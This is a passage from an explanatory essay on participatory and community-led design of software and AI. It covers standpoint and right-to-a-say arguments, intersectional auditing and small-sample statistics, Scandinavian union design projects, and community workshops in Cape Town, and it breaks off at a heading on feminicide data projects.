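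Harding's examples also raise doubts about the third premise, that designers can't learn what they need in other ways. She points out that Hegel wasn't a slave and Marx wasn't a factory worker, yet both learned from thinking about society from those positions. A conscientious designer might do the same and then design the product alone. Harding replies that this takes far more than good intentions, because people from dominant groups have to listen carefully, learn the other group's history, examine their own part in its disadvantage and take risks for its causes. Collins, whom she quotes, says other groups can help to develop Black feminist thought but can't produce it without Black women. These are plausible reasons to expect designers working alone to miss things. But standpoint theorists were mostly writing about research rather than products, and showing that designers do miss things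 would require comparing products designed with and without affected people.

### The argument from the right to a say

A separate argument for participation doesn't depend on what anyone knows. It has one empirical premise and one moral premise:

1. Some systems exercise power over people, for example by influencing whom officers search or who gets housing first. (Empirical)
2. People subject to such power have a right to a say in how it works, even if their input improves nothing. (Moral)

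This is the normative reason for participation that Delgado and colleagues identified. Voting rests on a similar idea, since adults don't have to prove that they choose governments wisely before they can vote. Patients can also refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it would help.

Collins argues that when Black women insist on defining themselves, they affirm their power as human subjects, whatever the definition says. She adds that a flattering stereotype can be just as bad as an insulting one if it still serves to control them. By the same reasoning, a scanner with better categories would still sort travellers into categories that someone else had chosen. However, Collins is writing about how people describe themselves. It would take further argument to show that affected travellers should share in running airport security, where other passengers have claims too.

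Anyone who makes this argument also has to specify who holds the right. Political theorists discuss an "all-affected principle", under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, it includes a man who uses an AirTag to stalk his former partner, since a safer design would affect him too. Limiting the right to people whom a system has power over would exclude him, but this limit suits public agencies better than consumer products. Apple doesn't govern a woman who has a tag hidden in her car, even though she can't opt out of its product.

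Residents have some say over the city's software because they elect the council. But applicants for emergency housing are a small minority, and a council election covers dozens of issues, so their votes give them very little influence over the software.

### What follows if only one argument holds

Advocates often make both arguments together. Harding, for example, wants scientists to join democratic projects for scientific reasons as well as moral and political ones. But the arguments imply different requirements for a design project, and the difference becomes clear if one of them fails.

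| Question | If only the argument from knowledge holds | If only the right to a say holds |
|---|---|---|
| Who should take part? | People who know something the designers don't | Everyone under the system's power, or people who answer to them |
| Could research replace participation? | Yes, if it produced the same knowledge | No |
| What if participants prefer a less accurate system? | Designers may overrule them | Their preference counts, within the limits of other people's rights |
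| When has participation failed? | When the system is no better for it | When participants could not influence the decision |

The difference matters for synthetic user research. If the only reason to involve housing applicants is their knowledge, a language model that predicted their complaints accurately enough could replace them. But if they have a right to a say, even a perfect prediction wouldn't replace them, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election.

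The right to a say could justify anything from a vote on the final design to a veto over the whole project. A city that accepted only this argument would have to involve applicants even if doing so made the software slightly worse.

The two arguments can also support including different people. If a standpoint takes political work to develop, the people who have one will often be activists, who may not be typical of their community. A transgender advocacy group probably understands the scanner better than most of the travellers it flags. But a traveller who has never heard of the group, or who disagrees with it, has as much right to a say as its director.

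## What intersectionality adds: overlapping groups and misleading averages

Anyone who wants to involve the people a system treats badly has to find them first, and checking one characteristic at a time can miss some of them. Crenshaw described how this happened in American courts, starting with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued their former employer over a round of layoffs.

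### The General Motors case

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, gave the numbers in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the company employed one Black woman at the plant, as a janitor. It kept women off most of the assembly line, citing Missouri laws that limited their working hours. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none were Black. After dropping the restriction in 1970, it hired 154 Black women in four years, 137 of them in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut about 2,200 of its 8,561 workers. A union agreement required it to lay off the most recent hires first, so every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

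The women argued that the layoff rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion. The trial judge refused to consider race and sex together, because he thought this would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. He also worried that new protected classes would multiply through "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Taking the two claims separately, he found no sex discrimination, because the company had employed women for years, and recommended joining the race claim to another lawsuit.

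Crenshaw points out that the women the company had employed were white, so the judge was treating white women's jobs as evidence about how the company treated Black women. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept his reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw also cites a 1980 decision that federal law does protect Black women.

In her second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. A Black woman wanted to use figures showing how few women of any race the company promoted. The court said that because she had complained as a Black woman, she might not represent white women, so she could use only the statistics on Black women. There were so few Black women that promoting just two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court did not think this shortfall proved discrimination.

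The word "intersectionality" comes from Crenshaw's comparison of discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injured person may have been hit from one direction or from several at once. A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both together, or discrimination that only Black women face.

### Collins's matrix of domination

Crenshaw's cases concern how institutions classify people's complaints. Collins (1990), in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, is more interested in how systems of oppression, such as racism, sexism and class exploitation, combine in a society. She calls this combination the "matrix of domination." She rejects the usual method of starting with gender and then adding race and class, because she thinks each system depends on the others. Most people also have a mixture of penalties and privileges.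 White women, for example, are disadvantaged by their gender but privileged by their race.

In *The Difference That Power Makes*, Collins (2017) uses "matrix" in an older sense, to mean not a table of numbers but a mould that shapes whatever is cast in it. The mould differs from country to country. The United States and Brazil both have a history of slavery, but racism, sexism and capitalism combine differently in each.

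Collins also divides power into four domains and illustrates them with efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 US election. Legal action to declare voters ineligible belongs to the structural domain, which covers laws and policies. Moving a polling station into the sheriff's office belongs to the disciplinary domain, where people use everyday rules to keep others subordinate. False stories about voter fraud belong to the cultural domain, and encouraging white citizens to patrol polling places belongs to the interpersonal domain.

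The same scheme helps explain the General Motors layoffs. Missouri's restrictions on women's work were structural, and "last hired, first fired" was a disciplinary rule that mentioned neither race nor sex. A count of the layoffs would show who lost their jobs, but not how an old restriction on women, jobs that only white women got and the seniority rule together produced that result. Collins doesn't claim that any one domain causes what happens in the others, so her scheme is useful as a checklist for an investigator but hard to test as a theory.

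### How averages can hide a group

People who audit software can repeat the trial judge's mistake. Suppose the city tests its housing software on four equal-sized groups and counts how often the software ranks people wrongly.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Black | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An auditor who compares a program's error rates for Black and white applicants finds that both are 10%. The rates for men and women are also 10%, so the program passes. Yet its error rate is 15% for Black women and 5% for Black men. The averages hide this difference because the effect of each characteristic depends on the other. Being a woman raises the error rate by 10 points for Black applicants and lowers it by 10 points for white applicants.

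White men do as badly as Black women in this example, and an audit that checks race and sex separately would miss both groups. Crenshaw noticed that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination is also making a claim that combines race and sex, since his employer may treat both white women and Black men well. She found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for that reason.

Computer scientists use "marginal fairness" to mean equal treatment on each characteristic separately. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes intersectional fairness as extending this to every combination of characteristics. According to research reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), standard methods can achieve marginal fairness while leaving severe gaps in intersectional fairness, and these gaps tend to grow with the number of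 characteristics.

Averages will rarely cancel exactly, but more often they will understate a problem. If the error rates were 5% for white men, 10% for white women and Black men, and 15% for Black women, the auditor would find a 5-point gap by race and another by sex. She would know that something was wrong, but not that Black women's error rate was 10 points higher than white men's.

### "Gender Shades" and later audits

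The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, which they rated on a scale developed by dermatologists.

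| Program | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Unlike in the housing example, an auditor who checked only gender would have found a problem here, because IBM's program got 20.3% of women wrong and 5.6% of men. But she would have missed how much worse the program did on darker-skinned women. Compared with lighter-skinned men, the error rate was 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to the rate for lighter-skinned men predicts 18.8% for darker-skinned women. The actual rate was 34.7%, which fits Crenshaw's phrase "greater than the sum" almost literally.

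Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% at IBM, 4.1% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests public criticism made the three original companies act, though they also knew which test they would face.

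In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, matching photographs of the same person. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, but the gap varied greatly between programs. In database searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. All these results describe software from 2019 or earlier and are a poor guide to error rates today.

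### When groups are too small to measure

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by two characteristics, and their collection included about 270 darker-skinned women. Each further yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups, so *k* characteristics give 2^*k* groups. Five give 32, and ten give 1,024. Many characteristics have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which multiply to 2,520 combinations, and raises the question of how to decide where to stop. The judge in the General Motors case feared this multiplication for legal reasons, but it is a problem for auditors because each group contains fewer people.

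The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the number of people. If the city has 960 test cases and checks five characteristics, each group will contain 30 people at best. With a measured error rate of 10%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/30), or about 11 points. The true rate could be close to zero or above 20%, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell the groups with 5% error rates from those with 15%. The formula is rough with only three errors, but a more exact method gives a range of about 2% to 27%, which is no more helpful. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take around 860 people in every group.

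Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if the software treats everyone alike, an auditor who checks 1,000 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about 50 to look unfair by chance. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing each gap with a fixed threshold raises false alarms about small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. His remedy, the method in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), uses a standard statistical test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. It also identifies a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to decide.

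Another approach counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. Under the scoring method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a gap of 10 points with a margin of 4 counts as 6, and the same gap with a margin of 11 counts as zero. This makes sense when engineers are training a model, because they might otherwise sacrifice accuracy to correct a gap that doesn't exist. In an audit, though, a zero is easy to misread, because it may mean either that the software is fair or that the group is too small for anyone to tell. Moore's claim ran into a similar difficulty in court.

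*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a dilemma in measuring fairness. Some measures combine estimates so uncertain that the result is meaningless. Others avoid this by lowering the standard for small groups, which the paper considers morally inadequate. For example, an influential definition by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point gap for a group that makes up 1% counts as 0.3 points. The paper argues that a better measure can avoid both faults. But even a good measure can't provide information about people missing from the data.

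### Asking people as well as measuring them

Advocates of participation conclude that designers should ask people about a system as well as measure its errors. This argument is strongest when a system fails people because of a rule or a missing option, since finding the problem doesn't require a large sample. For example, one traveller can report that a body scanner has only two buttons, and anyone can check.

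Asking the people affected helps less when the harm is a higher rate of ordinary mistakes. Thirty housing applicants can describe their own rejections, but they can't estimate the software's error rate any better than an auditor who has counted the same thirty cases. They can still suggest where the auditor should look. If several say the software penalises women who have moved to escape violence, the auditor can collect more such cases and test one group instead of a thousand, which reduces the risk of false alarms.

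*Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (Robertson, Magee and Soldatić, 2022) describes a project that used both methods. The researchers gave language models prompts that mentioned characteristics such as religion, and used a second program to score how positive the resulting sentences were. They also held workshops in Sydney, including one with 17 parents who had migrated from East Asia and cared full-time for autistic adult children. Because disability services operated only in English, the parents spoke English to their children even when their own was limited. One group designed a robot, based on the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon, that would learn a child's particular way of speaking and interpret it for other carers. Scoring sentences as positive or negative would not have revealed that need, but a workshop with 17 members of one support group can't establish how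 common the need is.

### Does a table of subgroups capture intersectionality?

Some critics think intersectionality requires more than better measurement. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that cited work on intersectionality, looking for six themes that included power, social context and social justice. The papers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to improving a fairness score across subgroups, and those that discussed power mostly meant power within AI development. The sample came from a single Google Scholar search, and three annotators assessed only 11 of the papers. Still, the finding fits more recent work such as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, which treats intersectional fairness as evaluating models on combinations of protected characteristics.

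Even if engineers brought the housing software's error rate to 10% for all four groups, the city would still have too few homes. It might also still rank applicants by their records and treat frequent moves as a sign of unreliability. Ovalle and colleagues want researchers to ask who made such choices, and to design systems with the groups such systems have harmed. But they don't reject subgroup measurement, and Crenshaw's cases suggest they are right not to, since Moore needed usable numbers and couldn't get them.

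Collins is more suspicious of numbers. In her 1990 text, she links "quantification and categorization" to a habit of dividing people into opposites and ranking one above the other. But in the same text she supports a proposal for courts to recognise Black women as a distinct protected class, which is also a category.

Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the problem of relying on categories to criticise the harm that categories cause. The theorist Jasbir Puar objects that race and gender, as fixed identities, are products of colonial thinking, so critics who rely on them strengthen what they oppose. The researcher Os Keyes criticises computer systems that make people identify as male or female to receive a service. A similar objection applies to *Gender Shades*, which scored programs on how well they sorted faces into two genders.

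In reply, Schelenz cites the Black feminist scholar Brittney Cooper, who argues that Black women in the United States need the state to recognise them before they can claim its protection. Buolamwini appealed to the state in this way when she testified to Congress about facial recognition. Schelenz thinks such appeals can relieve the worst discrimination while leaving the thinking behind it unchanged. They also depend on a receptive government, and in a 2025 order on AI the US government named intersectionality among the ideas it objects to. Schelenz recommends combining small practical gains with a deeper critique, and using the established categories strategically.

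Someone also has to choose which categories to compare. Schelenz finds that Black feminists have paid much more attention to race, gender and class than to language, religion and wealth. In her own research, Afghan refugee women in Germany tested a chatbot meant to help them settle. Some feared getting lost on the way to the immigration office but hesitated to ask strangers for directions, so they wanted spoken help in real time. Many also wanted privacy online, which Schelenz thinks may partly reflect religious expectations of women. An audit only by race and sex would not record any of these needs. Schelenz cites one list of 14 systems that divide society, which would produce 16,384 groups even if each had only two values.

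Personal accounts can also mislead. The theorist Jennifer Nash complains that writers on intersectionality often portray Black women as uniformly oppressed and overlook the advantages some have over others. Schelenz adds that describing people's experiences without the history behind them can make an injustice seem natural, so she wants researchers to present both.

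## How a community-led design process works

A city can easily invite thirty housing applicants to talk about its software, but it is harder to decide who sets the agenda, who pays for the applicants' time and what happens if they want something the city doesn't. Researchers worked out much of today's practice in the 1960s and 1970s, with trade unions in Scandinavia and with peasants and the poor in Latin America. In both places the participants had organisations of their own or were building them. Many later projects have borrowed the methods without the support of such organisations.

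### Unions and their agreements

In 1971, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a research project on computers with Kristen Nygaard. The original plan was for researchers to study the systems and local unions to comment. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn explains that union members couldn't use the findings in their daily work, so the two sides swapped roles. Groups of workers at four workplaces chose the problems, met at least twice a week and called on the researchers for help.

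The project led to a new kind of contract, the "data agreement", which the national federations of unions and employers signed in April 1975. It required managers to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems before acting on their decisions, in language a non-specialist could follow, and to let them see all the documentation. A Swedish law in force from 1977 made employers negotiate with the union before any major change in production. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, called it the country's greatest reform since universal suffrage, but the employer still made the decision if the talks failed.

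Events at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, show why unions wanted more than seats on a committee. In 1974 the State Railways announced a computer system that would break each repair into timed steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Management put at least one union representative on every project group, but according to Ehn, the representatives had almost no influence because the groups discussed technical details and never how to plan the work in future.

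In 1976 the union set up its own group of 14 people, advised by researchers from the DEMOS project. The group concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides had agreed on its design and use. The national union backed this position and management officially accepted it. Repair workers then drew up a plan for teams to carry out whole repairs and organise their own work.

The union went on to demand the right to negotiate a project's brief before work began, to approve the design methods and to run a parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment. These demands concern money, timing and permission rather than how to run a good workshop.

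### UTOPIA

Bargaining gave unions some influence over the systems that vendors sold, but the vendors offered few good alternatives. In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the UTOPIA project to design one. Five union members worked with researchers in Stockholm and Aarhus on software for laying out newspaper pages and processing images.

The researchers began with interviews and diagrams of information flows, which the graphic workers found too abstract. The project made more progress once everyone visited newspapers and vendors together and the team built mock-ups. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus, and colour slides that stood in for the changing screen. With these props, the workers could lay out a page much as they would on the finished system. Experienced workers may not be able to explain how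 they judge a layout, but they can do it while a designer watches, and they will notice when the simulated software makes the work harder.

The team wrote a specification for a Swedish supplier, Liber, which developed a pilot system. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* used the image-processing part in production, but Liber ran short of money before finishing the product and sold the rights. The methods lasted much longer than the software, but Ehn calls the process "really utopian" because ordinary companies, even in Scandinavia, didn't give skilled workers and researchers years to design tools together.

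The graphic workers owed their influence to their union, which had started the project and appointed representatives from four countries to follow it. The union's role also limited whom the project served. At the time, women typed journalists' typewritten text into the computer, and their jobs would disappear once journalists had their own computers. Two researchers had suggested that these typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, found little sign of this idea in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They see the project as part of the history Cockburn told in *Brothers*, in which men in the printing trades protected their craft at the expense of women and unskilled men.

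### Florence

Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig worked on their own project, Florence, in a large hospital from 1984 to 1987. The researchers chose nursing partly because most nurses were women, unlike the workers in the earlier union projects. A representative of the nurses' federation sat on the steering committee, and doctors and nursing assistants joined the project group.

In one hospital project, the designers observed work on the wards, and the nurses took training sessions and tried out new kinds of computer interface. The nurses could then suggest uses for a computer, including inventory lists, overviews of procedures and communication with the laboratory. *Design decisions and the sharing of power in PD* (Bratteteig and Wagner, 2014) describes how the project chose among these suggestions. Designers and nurses ranked their preferences in separate meetings, then compared the two lists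 at a negotiation meeting.

The nurses' first choice was support for the meeting where one shift reports to the next. The designers saw no technical challenge in it, but by then they knew enough about nursing to accept the nurses' reasons. The nurses soon sketched the screen they wanted, and their sketch became the specification. The designers kept to it even though it proved difficult to program.

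Staff used the system until the machine broke down, and the hospital later used the system as a specification when buying a replacement. In *The memoirs of two survivors*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig recount the last evaluation meeting, where the nurses found the system useful but couldn't fully explain why.

The nurses had influence because they knew the ward, and because the designers had agreed to negotiate and stuck to the result. Their influence was less secure than the Örebro workers', since other designers might have chosen the more interesting problem. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), who were researchers on the project, concluded in *User Participation* that Florence could not be said to support workplace democracy, because it concentrated on one profession and its daily tasks instead of the whole workplace. The project built what the nurses asked for, but a better tool for the shift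 meeting gave them no more say over staffing or over what the hospital bought next.

### What companies kept

Besides giving people a say, involving users has two practical benefits, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig. Designers learn more about the work, and users form realistic expectations and resist change less. A company can get both of these benefits without giving up any authority.

Ehn describes an early example from the late 1960s, when Swedish unions and employers began joint experiments with new ways of organising work. The employers' confederation liked the approach but not the joint control, and continued without the unions. At factories such as Volvo's in Kalmar, groups of workers gained some independence on the shop floor while the hierarchy above them stayed the same.

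By 2000 most developers at least claimed to support involving users early and testing cheap prototypes with them, according to Bødker and colleagues, who had all worked on UTOPIA. They wrote of themselves, "We have become more of designers than of politicians." Bjerknes and Bratteteig call the same change a move from politics to ethics. Laws and agreements had once protected workers during a design project, but that protection now depended on the conscience of the individual developer, who had no professional body to turn to when a conflict arose.

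Bødker and colleagues point out that strong unions in the early 1980s won laws and agreements, but the work hardly became more rewarding. Two decades later the unions were weaker, yet managers had made many of the changes the unions once proposed, and the work had improved. Someone who cares mainly about her daily tasks might prefer the later arrangement, but managers who grant improvements on their own terms can also withdraw them.

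### Participatory action research

In Latin America, researchers developed participatory methods outside the workplace, usually without any technology in mind. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire taught adults to read. His teams first listened to how people in a district talked and chose a few words that mattered there, such as *tijolo* (brick). A class would look at a picture of a familiar scene, discuss who built the houses and who lived in them, and then break the word into syllables to make new words.

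About 300 people in the town of Angicos took such a course in 1963, with around forty hours of classes. Brazil didn't let illiterate people vote, so learning to read could gain them the vote. The military government that seized power in 1964 ended the programme and jailed Freire, who then went into exile. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1968), he criticised "banking" education, in which a teacher deposits knowledge in passive students, and argued that people should investigate their own situation with the educator.

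The Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals-Borda did this kind of work in the early 1970s with peasants on the Caribbean coast who belonged to a national association whose members were occupying large estates. As Joanne Rappaport describes in *Cowards Don't Make History* (2020), the researchers collected older organisers' memories of earlier struggles over land, and the artist Ulianov Chalarka turned them into comic books. Peasants who couldn't read could follow the drawings and correct them. Fals-Borda called this returning of results "systematic devolution" and wanted it to happen throughout the research, not only at the end.

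The peasants' power came from their association and the land they held, and the researchers could add only information. The partnership was short-lived, partly because of disputes with the association's national leaders.

Participatory action research is now the general name for research in which people affected by a problem study it with trained researchers and then act on the findings. Its main lesson for designers is that a group that starts by investigating its own situation may decide that it needs a lawyer or a march rather than software. UTOPIA's participants, by contrast, knew from the beginning that they were designing newspaper software.

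### Later feminist frameworks

In *Feminist HCI* (2010), Shaowen Bardzell brought feminist theory into human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. She proposed six qualities for designers to pursue: pluralism, participation, advocacy, ecology, embodiment and self-disclosure. Some of these go beyond what a usability test would check. Ecology means considering everyone and everything a product affects, so the city would have to think about applicants as well as the caseworkers who use its housing software. Self-disclosure means that a system lets people see how it represents them, so an applicant could find out that the software had marked her as unreliable. Advocacy means that designers should work for social progress but also question their own authority to define it.

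The Design Justice Network's principles focus more on who runs the process. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock credits the first version to thirty people. Under the later list of ten, designers should act as facilitators rather than experts, judge a design by its effect on the community rather than their intentions, and work towards results the community controls. They should also look for what already works locally before designing anything new. In the housing project, this could mean finding out how tenants already help one another find rooms.

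*Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, sets out seven principles for people who collect and analyse data. Their paper *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) restates these for AI and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the housing software.

| Principle | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Examine power | Ask who benefits from ranking applicants and who suffers from its mistakes |
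| Challenge power | Use the records to argue for more homes as well as to ration existing ones |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Treat an applicant's fear of her partner as information about her need |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question categories on the form, such as "single" or "family" |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine the city's figures with what applicants and refuge workers know |
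| Consider context | Find out why people move often before counting it against them |
| Make labour visible | Credit and pay the people who label records or explain them |
| Environmental impact (2024) | Check whether a simpler program would do the job with less computing |
| Consent (2024) | Let applicants keep their records out of training without losing their place |

Principles this general often fail to settle a design choice. Suppose the team has to decide whether the application form should ask about domestic violence. Asking would help women who need to leave home quickly, but it would also create a record that a violent partner might find. "Consider context" and "embrace pluralism" support both sides, and so does listening to those most affected, because applicants will disagree.

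One reply is that principles mainly help a team decide what to ask, and that the people involved should make the choice. Another is to turn the principles into something more exact. Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AI for Abolition* with practitioners who settle conflicts without police or prisons by bringing together those who caused harm and those who suffered it. They interviewed nine practitioners across the United States, then checked and discussed the findings with six of them. One resulting principle was that violence creates more violence. The researchers used the full set of principles to write twelve questions for rating a language model's answers, such as whether an answer avoids words like "punishment" and "should". Raters would compare pairs of answers, score each answer on a five-point scale for every question and mark the passages that justified the score.

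A developer could use these questions to choose between two models, which nobody could do with the original principle. But whoever writes the questions gains influence, and the questions can conflict. An answer can score well on one question by encouraging practitioners to respect their own limits, and on another by encouraging them to rely on their community. Wang and colleagues had not yet run the ratings when they published, so it is unclear how often such conflicts would matter.

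### The same task in two processes

Suppose the city's housing department can't keep up with applications and has money for new software. In the first process below, a company designs the software in the usual user-centred way. In the second, a tenants' association and a women's refuge lead the work under terms much like those the Örebro union demanded.

| Step | User-centred design | Community-led design |
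|---|---|---|
| Picking the problem | The department asks for software that ranks applications | The association and the refuge investigate how people get housing, then agree a brief with the city |
| Inviting people | The company interviews caseworkers, who will use the software, and perhaps a few applicants | The two organisations recruit applicants, including people the city has rejected, and invite caseworkers |
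| Paying them | Designers and caseworkers earn their salaries, and applicants may get a voucher | The budget covers applicants' time, childcare and travel, and an engineer who answers to the association |
| Approving the design | The department's managers | The city and the association must both agree, and either can stop the project |
| Owning the result | The company owns the software and the city buys a licence | The association holds the rights to the design and its research, and the city may use them under agreed conditions |

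The first process could produce a good program. Caseworkers might ask for a shorter form and a clearer list, test three versions and get what they wanted within months. But if the software gave lower scores to people who moved often, the company would probably find out only if a caseworker happened to mention it.

In the second process, applicants would compare their cases before anyone wrote a specification. They might find that the city drops people from the waiting list when they move because its letters no longer reach them. Changing that rule and sending text messages could help more than a ranking. If everyone still wanted a ranking, the association could insist that it ignore changes of address.

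The second process would take longer and cost more, and the association's veto would cover only the software. The council would still decide how many homes to build. It could also lose patience and buy a ranking program from someone else, unless a law or contract prevented it. This is partly why the Scandinavian unions sought national agreements.

Even when the community leads, someone also has to plan the meetings and turn what people say into a design. Critics argue that facilitators therefore keep much of the power. Bratteteig and Wagner provide good evidence for this in their account of Sisom, a program that helps seriously ill children report their symptoms before they see a doctor. In the workshops, healthy schoolchildren contributed stories, drawings and their own words for symptoms. The designers later chose among these ideas without the children, by watching videos of the sessions.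 A graphic designer polished the chosen ideas, and the team showed them to the children as beautiful, finished pictures. Bratteteig and Wagner say the children were "seduced" into confirming the designers' choices.

One way to see who holds power in a design process is to divide it into four activities: coming up with options, choosing among them, building the chosen one and judging the result. Users tend to have most influence over the first and last. Designers dominate the building because they have the technical skills. The way options are chosen shows how seriously designers took everyone else, so a community can check a project by asking who helped choose.

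Bratteteig and Wagner accept that partial participation can be worthwhile. Sisom gave sick children more influence over what their doctors heard, although no child had made the main decisions. Users can also refuse to use a system as its designers intended. Both points are fair, but the first is a defence of the product and wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to a say in its design.

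### Workshops in Cape Town

*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay et al., 2026) describes an AI project that began with a community and had no product to test. It took place in Ocean View, a low-income suburb of Cape Town that the apartheid government established in 1968 for people it had classified as "Coloured" and forced out of nearby areas. Researchers from the University of Cape Town worked with Art Vibrations Inc. II, a local youth organisation founded in 1988. The organisation's leaders helped plan the workshops, recruited participants and led some sessions, and two of them co-wrote the paper.

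The project held three full-day workshops between October 2024 and February 2025. The 24 participants included teachers, home farmers, dancers and musicians. Local artists opened each workshop with their own impressions of AI, beginning with a robotic dance, a rap and a painting, to give people with little technical knowledge something to respond to. Participants tried Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and a farming chatbot, and saw a soil-less garden that AI helped to manage. At the second workshop they practised imagining future technologies by answering "what if" questions about their own fields, and at the third they designed for Ocean View as a whole.

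Cost was a major concern. One man asked whether he should spend 50 rand on "the robot" or on bread, and others mentioned the price of data and devices. Older participants worried that young people would stop coming to them for advice. Musicians feared programs that could imitate their voices, while dancers thought their work was fairly safe.

At home, most participants spoke Afrikaaps, which some people regard as a dialect of Afrikaans and others as a separate language. They had found no AI system that used it, so they included it in many of their designs. One group imagined an offline learning app that would talk to people in Afrikaaps and print a plan for finding a course or a job. The final workshop produced two designs, AlvinBot and Dinges. AlvinBot would work offline and offer lessons, free information and help with CVs. Dinges would translate between Afrikaaps and English, guide people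 to government services and give directions in informal settlements that existing maps leave out.

By the standards of the housing comparison, the project was partly community-led. Local leaders decided whom to invite, and participants chose which of Ocean View's problems to work on. But the researchers had already decided that the answer would involve AI. Even the last and broadest question asked what would happen if the group designed an AI system to solve local problems. Some of the ideas, such as growing plants in roof gutters and watering them with rain, hardly needed AI. Oluwatuyi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend more open questions.

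Participants received 200 rand (about $12) in airtime to try AI tools and 300 rand (about $18) for attending all the workshops. The second payment works out to 14 to 17 rand an hour, below the national minimum wage of 27.58 rand at the time. Attendance fell from 24 to 18 and then to 12, mainly because of caring duties and irregular work. As a result, only the half of the group who could spare a third Saturday designed AlvinBot and Dinges, and the whole group had come through the same local network. Higher pay and childcare might have kept more people in the workshops.

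The researchers also kept some control over the results. After the second workshop, the lead author reviewed the groups' designs, selected the ideas and quotations that had fed into each one, and shared the selection with the whole team, including the two community leaders. Sharing the selection was a better safeguard than the children had in Sisom, but the published account leaves out most of the other participants' rejected ideas.

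Nobody in Ocean View can use AlvinBot or Dinges yet, because both exist only as prototypes on paper. The researchers plan to build chatbots based on the designs and to develop an Afrikaaps language model. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply the Scandinavian tradition to AI. They think participation is most likely to work in projects like this one, which adapt existing models for a particular community. An Afrikaaps model would need a large collection of the residents' speech and writing. Before collecting it, the researchers and the community would have to agree on who owns it and who may refuse other uses of it.

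## Building data and labels with activists: the feminicide projects

People collect and label the examples an AI model learns from, and their choices determine much of what the model can recognise. Activists who record killings of women in the Americas have shared this work with university researchers since about 2020, through a project called Data Against Feminicide. Its leaders include Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, and Helena Suárez Val, who has recorded such killings in Uruguay for more than ten years. The project builds tools for groups that count these killings. It keeps no count of its own, according to *Honorary Mention*, Ars Electronica's page for an award the project won.

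### Why activists keep their own counts

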